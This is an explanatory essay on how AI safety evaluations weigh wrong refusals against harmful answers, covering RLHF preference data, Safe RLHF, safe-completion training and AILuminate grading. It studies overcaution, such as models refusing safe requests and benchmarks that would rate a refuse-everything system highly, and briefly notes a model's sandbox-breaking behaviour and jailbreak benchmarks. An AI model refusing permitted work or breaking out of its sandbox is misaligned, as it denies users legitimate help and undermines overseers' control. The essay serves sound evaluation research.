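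The company's filters involve a more explicit choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose "a wider safety margin" because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity, so its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. The decision rule supports this reasoning, since a more capable model can do more damage with a harmful answer, which raises k and lowers the threshold. Anthropic does not give a value for the ratio in that explanation.

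The same passage defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". This definition is narrower than other evaluators' definitions of over-refusal. If Anthropic decides that its classifier should block a whole category of security work, blocking a harmless request in that category does not count as a false positive. Anthropic could therefore report fewer false positives by broadening what it intends to block, just as a test designer can lower an over-refusal rate by relabelling requests.

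A wrong refusal may also do less harm if another model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable's filter blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older or less capable Claude model responds. Someone with a harmless question may still get a usable answer, which lowers c_r and justifies more blocking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company also offers the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos, to organisations it has vetted. Vetting should reduce the share of harmful requests, so a company could apply one cost ratio to both groups of customers and still block far fewer requests from the vetted ones.

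Anthropic, which released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and maintains that the safeguards are just as robust. The count includes both correct and wrong blocks, so the drop alone could mean either fewer wrong refusals or more harmful answers. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 earlier blocks were correct. If the new filter makes only 450 blocks and still catches the same 50 harmful requests, wrong blocks fall from 950 to 400, and the new filter is better however the two errors are weighed. If it catches only 40, wrong blocks fall by 540 but 10 more harmful requests get through, so it is better only for someone who thinks one harmful answer is less bad than 54 wrong refusals.

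## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

An error count treats every response as right or wrong, but responses also differ by degree. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars that start without a key, and an evaluator scores three possible answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for harm:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: a detailed explanation, including the equipment | 9 | 3 |
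| B: a general overview, with advice for owners | 6 | 1 |
| C: a bare refusal | 1 | 0 |

No answer is better than another on both scales, because the more helpful answers are also more harmful. To say which is best, the evaluator has to combine the two scales into one score. Developers also have to do this when they train a model by rewarding answers that score well. If a developer and an evaluator combine the scales differently, a model can fail a test by doing what its developer trained it to do.

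### A weight, a limit or strict priority

A weighted sum multiplies harm by a weight and subtracts the result from helpfulness. The weight is the number of helpfulness points the evaluator would give up to avoid one point of harm, much like the cost ratio for refusals.

| Weight on harm | A | B | C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| 6 | −9 | 0 | 1 | C |

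A is best at any weight below 1.5, B between 1.5 and 5, and C above 5.

An evaluator can instead set a limit on harm and choose the most helpful answer within it. With a limit of 1, the evaluator chooses B, and with a limit of 3, A. An evaluator who gives harmlessness strict priority chooses the least harmful answer, which is C, and uses helpfulness only to break ties. The choice would still be C if B's harm were 0.001.

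A limit on harm can select an answer that no weight would. Suppose a fourth answer, D, scores 7 for helpfulness and 2 for harm. D beats B only if the weight is below 1, and beats A only if the weight is above 2, so D never has the highest weighted sum. But a harm limit of 2 selects D, because D is the most helpful answer within that limit.

The ranking under strict priority depends on how finely the evaluator measures harm. A judge model that records only "safe" or "unsafe" might label both B and C safe. B would then rank higher because it is more helpful, although the rule and the answers have not changed.

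Weighted sums also depend on the scale of each score. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment that gave equal weight to harmlessness, conciseness and helpfulness, using word count up to 120 as a stand-in for helpfulness. A toxicity classifier scored harmlessness from 0 to 1, and the model averaged 0.999 before training. Improving harmlessness could therefore raise the average total by only 0.001. The researchers explain that the classifier detects toxic language rather than unsafe help. For example, a polite, accurate guide to stealing cars would score well.

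Researchers often try several weights instead of defending one. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports results for five weights from 0.2 to 0.8, which trace a frontier of possible compromises. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also varies the weight. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but a developer has to choose one weight for the model it releases. The first study also reports an overall comparison by a judge model instructed to prioritise harmlessness, so whoever wrote the instructions made a choice that the frontier leaves open.

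### Separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected the preferences that much later research relies on. They paid crowdworkers to talk to language models and choose between two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the crowdworkers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the *more harmful* response, so the other one counted as the harmless choice.

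The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues deliberately left both terms undefined and mostly let the crowdworkers interpret them. When the researchers judged a sample of the comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

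They used the comparisons to train preference models, which score a response by predicting how people would choose. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so such a model was systematically choosing the wrong response. Preference models trained on both kinds of data could learn to predict both kinds of choice, and larger ones did so better and were less sensitive to the proportions of each kind in the training data.

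The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to produce responses that the preference model scores highly. Early versions became overcautious and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to learn. A model can do well on a harmful request by recognising it and replying that it can't answer, whereas helpfulness takes a different skill for each task.

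They partly corrected this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training. The share of prompts acted as a weight, although nobody had to state how much helpfulness a given reduction in harm was worth.

They also blamed their method of collecting data. People always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of good replies to harmful requests later in a conversation. They had hoped to train a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. The model could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to respond in this way.

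Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict in recent measurements. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) used one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness to rank responses from a language model not yet optimised for either. The two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order only 26 percent of the time, both on Bai and colleagues' data and on another safety dataset, BeaverTails. Unrelated scores would agree 50 percent of the time.

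These figures describe particular prompts, and both datasets contain many harmful requests. The more useful response to a request for help planning a robbery will nearly always be the more harmful one, whereas the two goals hardly conflict when someone asks for a recipe. Huang and Lin (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, argue that the prompt itself limits how well any response can do on both scales. They rewrite training prompts so that a response can score well on more than one scale. An evaluator who rewrote test prompts the same way would also find less conflict, even if the model were no better at handling the original ones.

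### A limit on harm and its price

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues replaced the single preference score with two. A reward model estimates how helpful people would find a response, and a cost model estimates how harmful they would find it. Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d.

A computer cannot easily maximise one quantity while holding another below a limit, so the method turns the limit into a penalty. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes it out, training maximises the average of

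reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. If the average cost is above the limit, λ rises and harm becomes more expensive. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls. At any moment, the model is learning from a weighted sum in which λ is the weight on harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents the dataset of that name and tests the method on a small model, Alpaca-7B, likewise describes λ as controlling "the weighting of cost".

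The developer therefore chooses a limit on average harm, which determines λ, the amount of helpfulness the model must give up to avoid one more point of harm. Suppose the limit is 2 and the model can vary its answer among A, B and C. The most helpful policy gives A half the time and B half the time, for an average helpfulness of 7.5. This policy is optimal when λ is 1.5, at which A and B both score 4.5. If the developer tightens the limit to 0.5, the best policy alternates between B and C, and λ rises to 5. Avoiding a point of harm now means giving up more than three times as much helpfulness as before, which the developer would not reveal by announcing only the limits.

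The example also shows that a model can meet an average limit while many of its answers exceed it. Half of the answers have a harm of 3, although the limit is 2. This may be acceptable for rude remarks, but few people would let a model offset a usable weapon recipe with many harmless answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit.

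Later methods address both points. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one requires high confidence that the limit holds, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates an answer. All of these methods still need someone to decide how much harm is acceptable, on a scale the cost model learned from people's comparisons.

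### What counted as harmless

Those comparisons may not mean what their names suggest. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset that Bai and colleagues released, which developers had by then used to train more than 200 models. They read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations in which crowdworkers had made a "harmless" choice, and sorted the chosen responses into three groups:

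| Chosen "harmless" response | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refuses, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: misunderstands, repeats the question or produces nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: answers the request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

The harmful responses are in the dataset because people chose them over worse ones. These people followed the instructions from Bai and colleagues, but their choices show only which of two responses was less harmful. The unhelpful responses may do more damage in training, since a model that imitates them learns to avoid harm by seeming confused.

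To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had received little or no safety training, and gave them the safe and unsafe requests of XSTest:

| Model and training data | Refused safe requests | Refused unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large, both | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B, both | 16.0% | 44.2% |
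| OPT 2.7B, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B, both | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The models did learn something from the harmlessness data, since they refused unsafe requests far more often than safe ones, but Youden's J was only between 0.27 and 0.37. After training on both kinds of data, GPT-2 Large used the word "sorry" in 20 percent of its outputs, often to say that it had not understood. The audit detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the outputs counted as refusals in the table were probably expressions of confusion.

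The audit is limited because the researchers did the annotation themselves, with one person reading each conversation, and the models were small and old. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models handled the two goals better, so the refusal rates may be a poor guide to those of a large model trained on the same data. But the finding about the labels doesn't depend on model size, and it fits Bai and colleagues' complaint that their data contained few examples of good replies.

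Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset. Half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually presenting it as a consequence of safety rather than of crude objectives or poor data. The researchers accept that the two goals can conflict, as when someone asks for instructions for a murder, but they object to using that conflict to excuse a model that refuses a safe question because it mentions an ethnic group. Their objection seems right because nobody's values require that refusal, so better data could prevent it without making anyone worse off.

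### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI changed what it rewards in training with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously.

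Under the new method, called safe-completion training, one model scores the response for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

h × s

A response that severely violates OpenAI's safety policy gets a safety score (s) of 0, and one with a minor or borderline violation gets a score between 0 and the maximum. A response can earn a high helpfulness score (h) directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

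Multiplication is a fourth way to combine the scales. Unlike a weighted sum, it lets no amount of helpfulness make up for a severe violation. But it does allow helpfulness to make up for a minor one, and how often this happens depends on how the evaluator converts harm into s. Take the three answers about car theft, divide helpfulness by 10, and let s fall steadily from 1 at no harm to 0 at some level of harm that counts as severe:

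| Harm that counts as severe | A | B | C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | A |
| 4 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.23 | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | B |

The best answer changes from A to B when the severe level drops below 7. A refusal as bare as C wins only if that level drops below 1.2. Under this rule, a developer who wants refusals has to make them useful, because a completely useless refusal would earn 0, the same reward as a severe violation.

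Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, that also differed in many other ways. Judge models scored GPT-5 Thinking as safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the experimental pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the other prompts, so the new training probably does not account for all of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage.

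The judge models rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, but only for safe responses. This favours the new method. When a refusal-trained model answers a dual-use question in too much detail, the comparison drops what may have been a very helpful response and keeps the model's bare refusals. The ratings by people avoid this problem, because three to five reviewers compared complete pairs of responses to each of 2,000 prompts:

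| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so the result does not depend on accepting that policy. When they had to choose the response that better balanced helpfulness and avoiding harm, they usually chose the safe-completion model's as well, and each reviewer could decide how to weigh the two.

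The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a judge model rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. A count of unsafe responses would not show this difference.

Safe-completion training moves the value choices from the decision to refuse into the safety policy and the two scores. OpenAI's earlier policy required models to refuse any request for "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which permits a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a practical guide. Someone has to decide how much lowering is material. The model must also refuse a user who states a clear intent to harm, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else, so the request matters as well as the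 answer.

Written policies can also combine the goals without a formula. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports a preference for responses that both comply with policy and are more helpful. The policy works like a limit on harm, and the responses that satisfy it are compared on helpfulness.

### Whether the trade-off is disappearing

If one method can improve both safety and helpfulness, developers might eventually not have to trade one for the other. Kim and Kumar (2026) report progress toward this in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They trained a small model, SEAR-1.5B, to reason before answering. On harmful prompts, they gave it one reward for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and another for giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

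Kim and Kumar's idea is that a model has to consider how a request could be harmful to tell whether it is. One reward applies to the reasoning and the competing reward applies to the answer, so they are not a new way of weighing helpfulness against harm. When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning became increasingly harmful and the model became less helpful on harmless prompts. They solved this by applying each reward only to its own part of the response.

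One evaluation of SEAR-1.5B and other models combined safety and compliance in a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of their squares. Safety was the share of attacks that a model resisted, and compliance was the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that it did not refuse. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a model trained only on the safety of its answers to harmful prompts and 0.909 for TARS-7B, an earlier and much larger model.

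A quadratic mean is an odd choice for measuring balance because it favours lopsided results. A model that refused everything would score 1 on safety and 0 on compliance, for a combined score of 0.71. A model that scored 0.70 on both would get 0.70 and rank below it. Multiplying the two rates instead would give the first model 0 and the second 0.49. The distortion is small when both rates are high, so it probably doesn't explain SEAR-1.5B's lead, but readers can't tell from the combined score how much of the gain was in safety and how much in compliance.

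Other projects improve what the model says when it declines. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock refusal sentence, reduced wrong refusals at a similar level of safety. Training on the stock sentences had apparently made models react to superficial features of a request.

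*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that training a reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness creates tension within it. The results also complicate the idea of a single helpfulness scale. Reward models trained for helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, but those trained for harmlessness did better on tests designed to catch answers that seem helpful but are imprecise or wrong.

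These results are compatible because a better model can lead people to choose the same answer more often even if their values still differ. Suppose a developer improves the overview of car theft so that it scores 8 for helpfulness and still scores 1 for harm. Evaluators with weights of 1, 2 and 6, who had chosen three different answers, would now all choose this one. An evaluator who gives strict priority to harmlessness would keep choosing the refusal until the overview's harm score fell to zero.

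## Setting a pass mark for a benchmark

In the earlier example, a model with an under-refusal rate of 3 percent passed because the evaluator had set the pass mark at 5 percent. Nothing in the test results shows why the evaluator chose 5 percent instead of 1 or 10.

### Three kinds of pass mark

An absolute pass mark is a fixed limit, such as harmful answers to at most 1 percent of test requests. Whoever sets it accepts that rate of harmful answers, regardless of how other systems perform.

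A relative pass mark depends on how other systems perform. A dangerous system can therefore pass if the others are dangerous too, and a system that passed last year can fail this year without having changed if the others have improved.

A pass mark based on added harm compares the harm people could do with the system to the harm they could do without it. It accepts any harm that people could already do with a search engine or another tool.

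The same results can pass one of these marks and fail another. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 240 of 12,000 test requests, or 2 percent. It fails an absolute limit of 1 percent, but it passes a relative test if the comparison system's rate is 3 percent. If 200 of the 240 answers only repeat what a quick search would have found, the remaining 40 are 0.33 percent of all requests, and the system passes a 1 percent limit on added harm.

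Added harm is hard to measure because the available alternatives keep changing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four AI companies, has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain if existing models or tools already allow the same thing. As those tools become more dangerous, the same jailbreak will get a lower rating, even though nobody is safer.

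### How AILuminate assigns grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, uses all three kinds of mark. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which tests a chatbot with 12,000 confidential prompts. There are 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, which range from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified professional advice. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some of whom try simple tricks such as claiming to be safety researchers. A group of judge models decides whether each response violates a written standard, and the share of violating responses determines the grade:

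| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

"Excellent" is an absolute mark and allows 12 violating responses in 12,000. The other grades are relative to a reference rate. To set it, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (a measure of a model's size), and uses the violation rate of the worse one. At least two such systems will therefore always earn "Good" or better, however unsafe they are.

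Added harm affects which responses are labeled violations. Unless a user shows malicious intent, the standard lets a system give generic, high-level information, much as a search engine does. Whether a response counts as a violation therefore depends partly on what people can easily find elsewhere.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives English results for 15 systems. It rates none "Excellent", four "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". The list includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("Very Good") and GPT-4o ("Good"), both from 2024, so it is little help for choosing among current models. Adding an output filter raised two Mistral models from "Fair" to "Good".

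The choice of reference also strongly affects the grades. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is open and small enough to be eligible as the reference, was graded "Very Good", meaning it had at most half as many violations as the actual reference. If MLCommons had used the better of the two best small systems instead of the worse one, the upper limit on violations for "Good" would have been at most half as high, and a system exactly as safe as the actual reference would have been graded "Fair" at best.

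MLCommons has since extended the benchmark to other languages without changing the grading scale. In the French results, Gemma 2 9B is only "Good", while the filtered version of Mistral Large has risen to "Very Good". Because grades are relative to a reference, readers cannot tell whether the system or the reference behaves differently in French. MLCommons lists systems from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia whose makers forbid benchmarking or asked it to leave out their results. If the maker of one of the two best small systems did the same, the reference would become easier to match.

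In a draft of the Chinese version, MLCommons rates three of 15 anonymous systems "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the organisation had benchmarked 109 models across all its tests by May 2026.

One of those tests, MLCommons' draft *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, measures resistance to jailbreaks. It grades the safety of 39 anonymous systems before any attack, and again none is "Excellent" and three are "Very Good". The grade boundaries are 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 percent violating responses, which implies a reference rate of about 15.4 percent. A system could violate the standard in more than a fifth of its responses and still be "Good", so the grade indicates little about the amount of harm. The judge and the selection of prompts differ from those of version 1.0, so these results are not evidence that small models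 have become less safe.

In its answers to common questions about version 1.1, MLCommons describes the grade "Good" as a "competitive" level of safety in one place and the "minimum acceptable" level in another. Comparing a system with others can show that it is competitive, but calling it acceptable requires a judgement about harm. Being competitive makes a system acceptable only if the best small open models are safe enough, and MLCommons doesn't argue in these answers that they are.

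A relative scale does help buyers compare systems. If the only mark were 0.1 percent, every system in these lists would fail, and a buyer would not learn which was safest. Ghosh and colleagues also expect the reference to improve, which would gradually make the grades stricter. If it improved enough, the absolute and relative marks could conflict. With a reference rate of 0.03 percent, a system with a rate of 0.1 percent would meet the conditions for both "Excellent" and "Poor".

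### One grade for twelve hazards

Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade for non-specialists who face a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy or release a system. But the grading scale does not set a minimum grade for a yes. It also gives every violation the same weight, so tax advice without a disclaimer counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas. A system could still be graded "Excellent" overall if all 12 of the violating responses allowed at that grade were to prompts about weapons, a violation rate of 1.2 percent for that hazard.

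An average of several tests can hide a low score on one of them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduces scores from HELM Safety, a set of five tests run by Stanford University. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84 out of 1 but scored 0.40 on one of the tests, HarmBench. It would still pass if the pass mark were an average of 0.80.

AILuminate also publishes a grade for each of its twelve hazards. This helps buyers who know which hazards matter to them. The developer of a homework helper, for example, may worry a lot about self-harm and very little about defamation. But people who need a single grade because they are not specialists are the least likely to look at all twelve grades.

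MLCommons warns that good results on the French test show only that the test has not found critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. If so, a poor grade is a much stronger reason to reject a system than a good grade is to accept one. A company deciding whether to release a powerful new model also needs other evidence.

The standard also reflects mostly American assumptions, although one of its goals is to enable an international standard. A global team wrote the prompts and guidelines, but in American English and in line with US cultural norms, without a public comment period. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false, whereas South Korea, for example, can punish some true statements too. The standard accepts responses that demean people for their political affiliation. MLCommons applies the same policy in every language, which keeps the results comparable but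 means that a French or Chinese grade measures compliance with largely American rules.

### Whether a system could pass by refusing everything

The standard defines unacceptable responses by what they contain or do. For violent crime, a response is unacceptable if it enables, encourages or endorses the crime. A plain refusal doesn't violate the standard for any of the 12 hazards, and the guidance on professional advice explicitly accepts refusals. If the judges applied the standard correctly, a program that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt would have no violating responses and be rated "Excellent". MLCommons concedes that a system could be safe but useless, though it considers such a system an outlier.

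Its integrity rules might not exclude the program either. They forbid developers to study the hazard categories and then tune a system to selectively refuse questions about those topics, but a program that refused everything would not be selective.

A realistic worry is that AILuminate will favor a model that is somewhat too cautious, because the benchmark does not measure over-refusal. Suppose one model violates the standard in 1 percent of its responses, and another does so in 0.6 percent but also refuses a fifth of ordinary medical questions. AILuminate would rank the second model higher.

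Other benchmarks do measure over-refusal. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and publishes an over-refusal score beside the risk score. But it ranks models by the risk score alone, so a model that refused everything would also come first there, though readers could see why from its over-refusal score. HELM Safety includes XSTest, which contains safe requests, in its average score.

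An evaluator can solve this problem by adding a second pass mark for over-refusal. Together, the two marks imply how much each error matters relative to the other.

### How much data a pass mark needs

Even a clean test leaves an upper bound on the true rate, such as the 0.46 percent for Qwen-2.5-32B. If a system's true rate is r and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

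1. Set (1 − r)^n = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n.

An evaluator therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 0.1 percent. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts are enough, since no failures across all of them would put the upper bound at 0.025 percent. But the benchmark applies the same scale to each hazard, with only 1,000 prompts per hazard. A system with no violating responses about weapons would be rated "Excellent" for that hazard, though its true violation rate could be as high as 0.3 percent.

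AILuminate also grades a system by its observed rate and does not require the upper bound to be below the mark. These are the chances that a system would have 12 or fewer violating responses in 12,000, assuming that the judges make no mistakes:

| True violating rate | Expected violating responses | Chance of "Excellent" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 6 | 99% |
| 0.10% | 12 | 58% |
| 0.15% | 18 | 9% |
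| 0.20% | 24 | 0.5% |

An evaluator who wanted to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 0.1 percent before passing a system would allow at most 6 violating responses. One who wanted the same confidence that the rate was above 0.1 percent before failing it would require at least 19. Results from 7 to 18 support neither conclusion with that confidence. Setting the limit at 6 requires the developer to prove the system safe, setting it at 18 requires the critic to prove it unsafe, and setting it at 12 favors neither side.

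The calculation assumes independent trials, but test designers often write several versions of one prompt. If 12,000 prompts came in 1,200 groups of ten, and a system always treated all ten prompts in a group alike, the test would amount to 1,200 independent trials. With no failures, the upper bound would be 0.25 percent, above the pass mark. Ghosh and colleagues allowed suppliers to generate variants as long as they were not essentially the same prompt, so the real reduction in independent trials is probably much smaller.

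Adding more prompts of the same kind also would not show how a system handles other kinds of request. The benchmark does not cover expert attackers who adapt to a particular model, and Ghosh and colleagues expect them to get a much higher rate of unsafe responses.

### Errors by the judge models

The false-safe rate is the share of violating responses that judge models accept, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of acceptable responses that they mark as violations. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's judges to keep the false-safe rate low, which makes the false-unsafe rate high. They reason that most systems have had safety training and seldom produce violations, so the judges must catch the few that occur.

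When violations are rare, even a low false-unsafe rate can account for most of the reported violations. Suppose a system gives 6 violating responses in 12,000, or 0.05 percent, which is half the 0.1 percent limit for "Excellent". The judges catch all 6 but also wrongly flag 1 percent of the 11,994 acceptable responses, or about 120. The reported rate is then 126 in 12,000, or 1.05 percent, more than ten times the limit. Only about 5 percent of the flagged responses are real violations, a low positive predictive value caused by the low base rate.

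A system with no violations would also fail, because the judges would wrongly flag 120 of its responses. "Excellent" is attainable only if the judges wrongly flag no more than about one acceptable response in a thousand. No system has been rated "Excellent", but this may be due to the judges' errors as much as to the systems.

One remedy would be for people to reread the 126 flagged responses and discard the false alarms. This would take much less work than measuring the false-unsafe rate and subtracting it, because estimating a rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 points would require people to label about 38,000 acceptable responses, more than three times as many as the test contains. It would then make sense to tune the judges for few false "safe" verdicts, since people can correct false alarms but would never see violations that the judges missed. In version 1.0, people check only a small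 percentage of responses.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias matters less for the relative grades because it affects the reference too. It would largely cancel if MLCommons subtracted one rate from the other, but MLCommons divides them. Suppose that the reference truly violates the standard in 2 percent of its responses, and that the judges miss nothing but wrongly flag 5 percent of acceptable responses. The reference's reported rate is then 6.9 percent, and other systems would get these grades:

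| True rate | Correct grade | Reported rate | Reported rate divided by 6.9% | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 5.0% | 0.72 | Good |
| 1% | Very Good | 6.0% | 0.86 | Good |
| 3% | Fair | 7.9% | 1.14 | Good |
| 6% | Poor | 10.7% | 1.55 | Fair |

The bias pulls every system's grade towards the reference. A perfectly safe system gets the same grade as one that violates the standard in 3 percent of its responses.

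The draft jailbreak benchmark shows how difficult it can be to find a good judge. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, compared five candidates using a set of 921 items with known answers, which they altered with various attack techniques. The last column shows the rate that each candidate would report if 19 percent of responses were true violations:

| Candidate | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Reported violating rate |
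|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 22% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

No candidate is better than another on both kinds of error. Goel and colleagues chose candidate 1 for its balance of errors, and say they consider false "safe" verdicts the more important error. They still did not choose candidate 3, which misses fewer violations, because it wrongly flags three quarters of acceptable responses.

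Candidate 1, as judge, classified an average of 40 percent of the 39 systems' responses under attack as violations of the standard. If the judge's measured error rates apply to those responses, the true figure is about 19 percent. MLCommons acknowledges that these error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

### The four-fifths rule

US employment law has had a conventional cutoff for almost fifty years. In August 1978, four federal agencies jointly adopted guidelines on how employers may use tests and other methods of choosing staff. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the guidelines were meant to meet a long-recognised need for uniform principles and to apply the same principles to the federal government as to other employers. The Labor Department's version was still in the code in June 2026.

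The four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) sets a relative mark that compares groups of people instead of systems. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate, federal enforcement agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method puts that group at a substantial disadvantage. For example, an employer that hires 60 percent of male applicants and 45 percent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and falls below the mark.

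The rule ignores the number of applicants, so it can disagree with a test of statistical significance, which asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) |
| Women hired | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2,250 of 5,000 (45%) |
| Ratio | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Below the mark | Above the mark |
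| p value | 0.65 | Less than 0.000001 |

The small employer fails the rule, although chance could easily explain its gap. Hiring one more woman would have raised its ratio to exactly 0.80, which meets the rule. The large employer meets the rule, although chance almost certainly doesn't explain its gap. It hired 250 fewer women than it would have if the rates had been equal.

A significance test also relies on a convention, usually a 5 percent cutoff, and with enough applicants it will detect gaps too small to matter. The guidelines let agencies act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and disregard a larger one if it is based on small numbers.

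*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the rule as intuitively appealing and easy to calculate but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. One difficulty is that the ratio depends on whether people count acceptances or rejections. If an employer accepts 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but the second group's rejection rate is five times the first group's.

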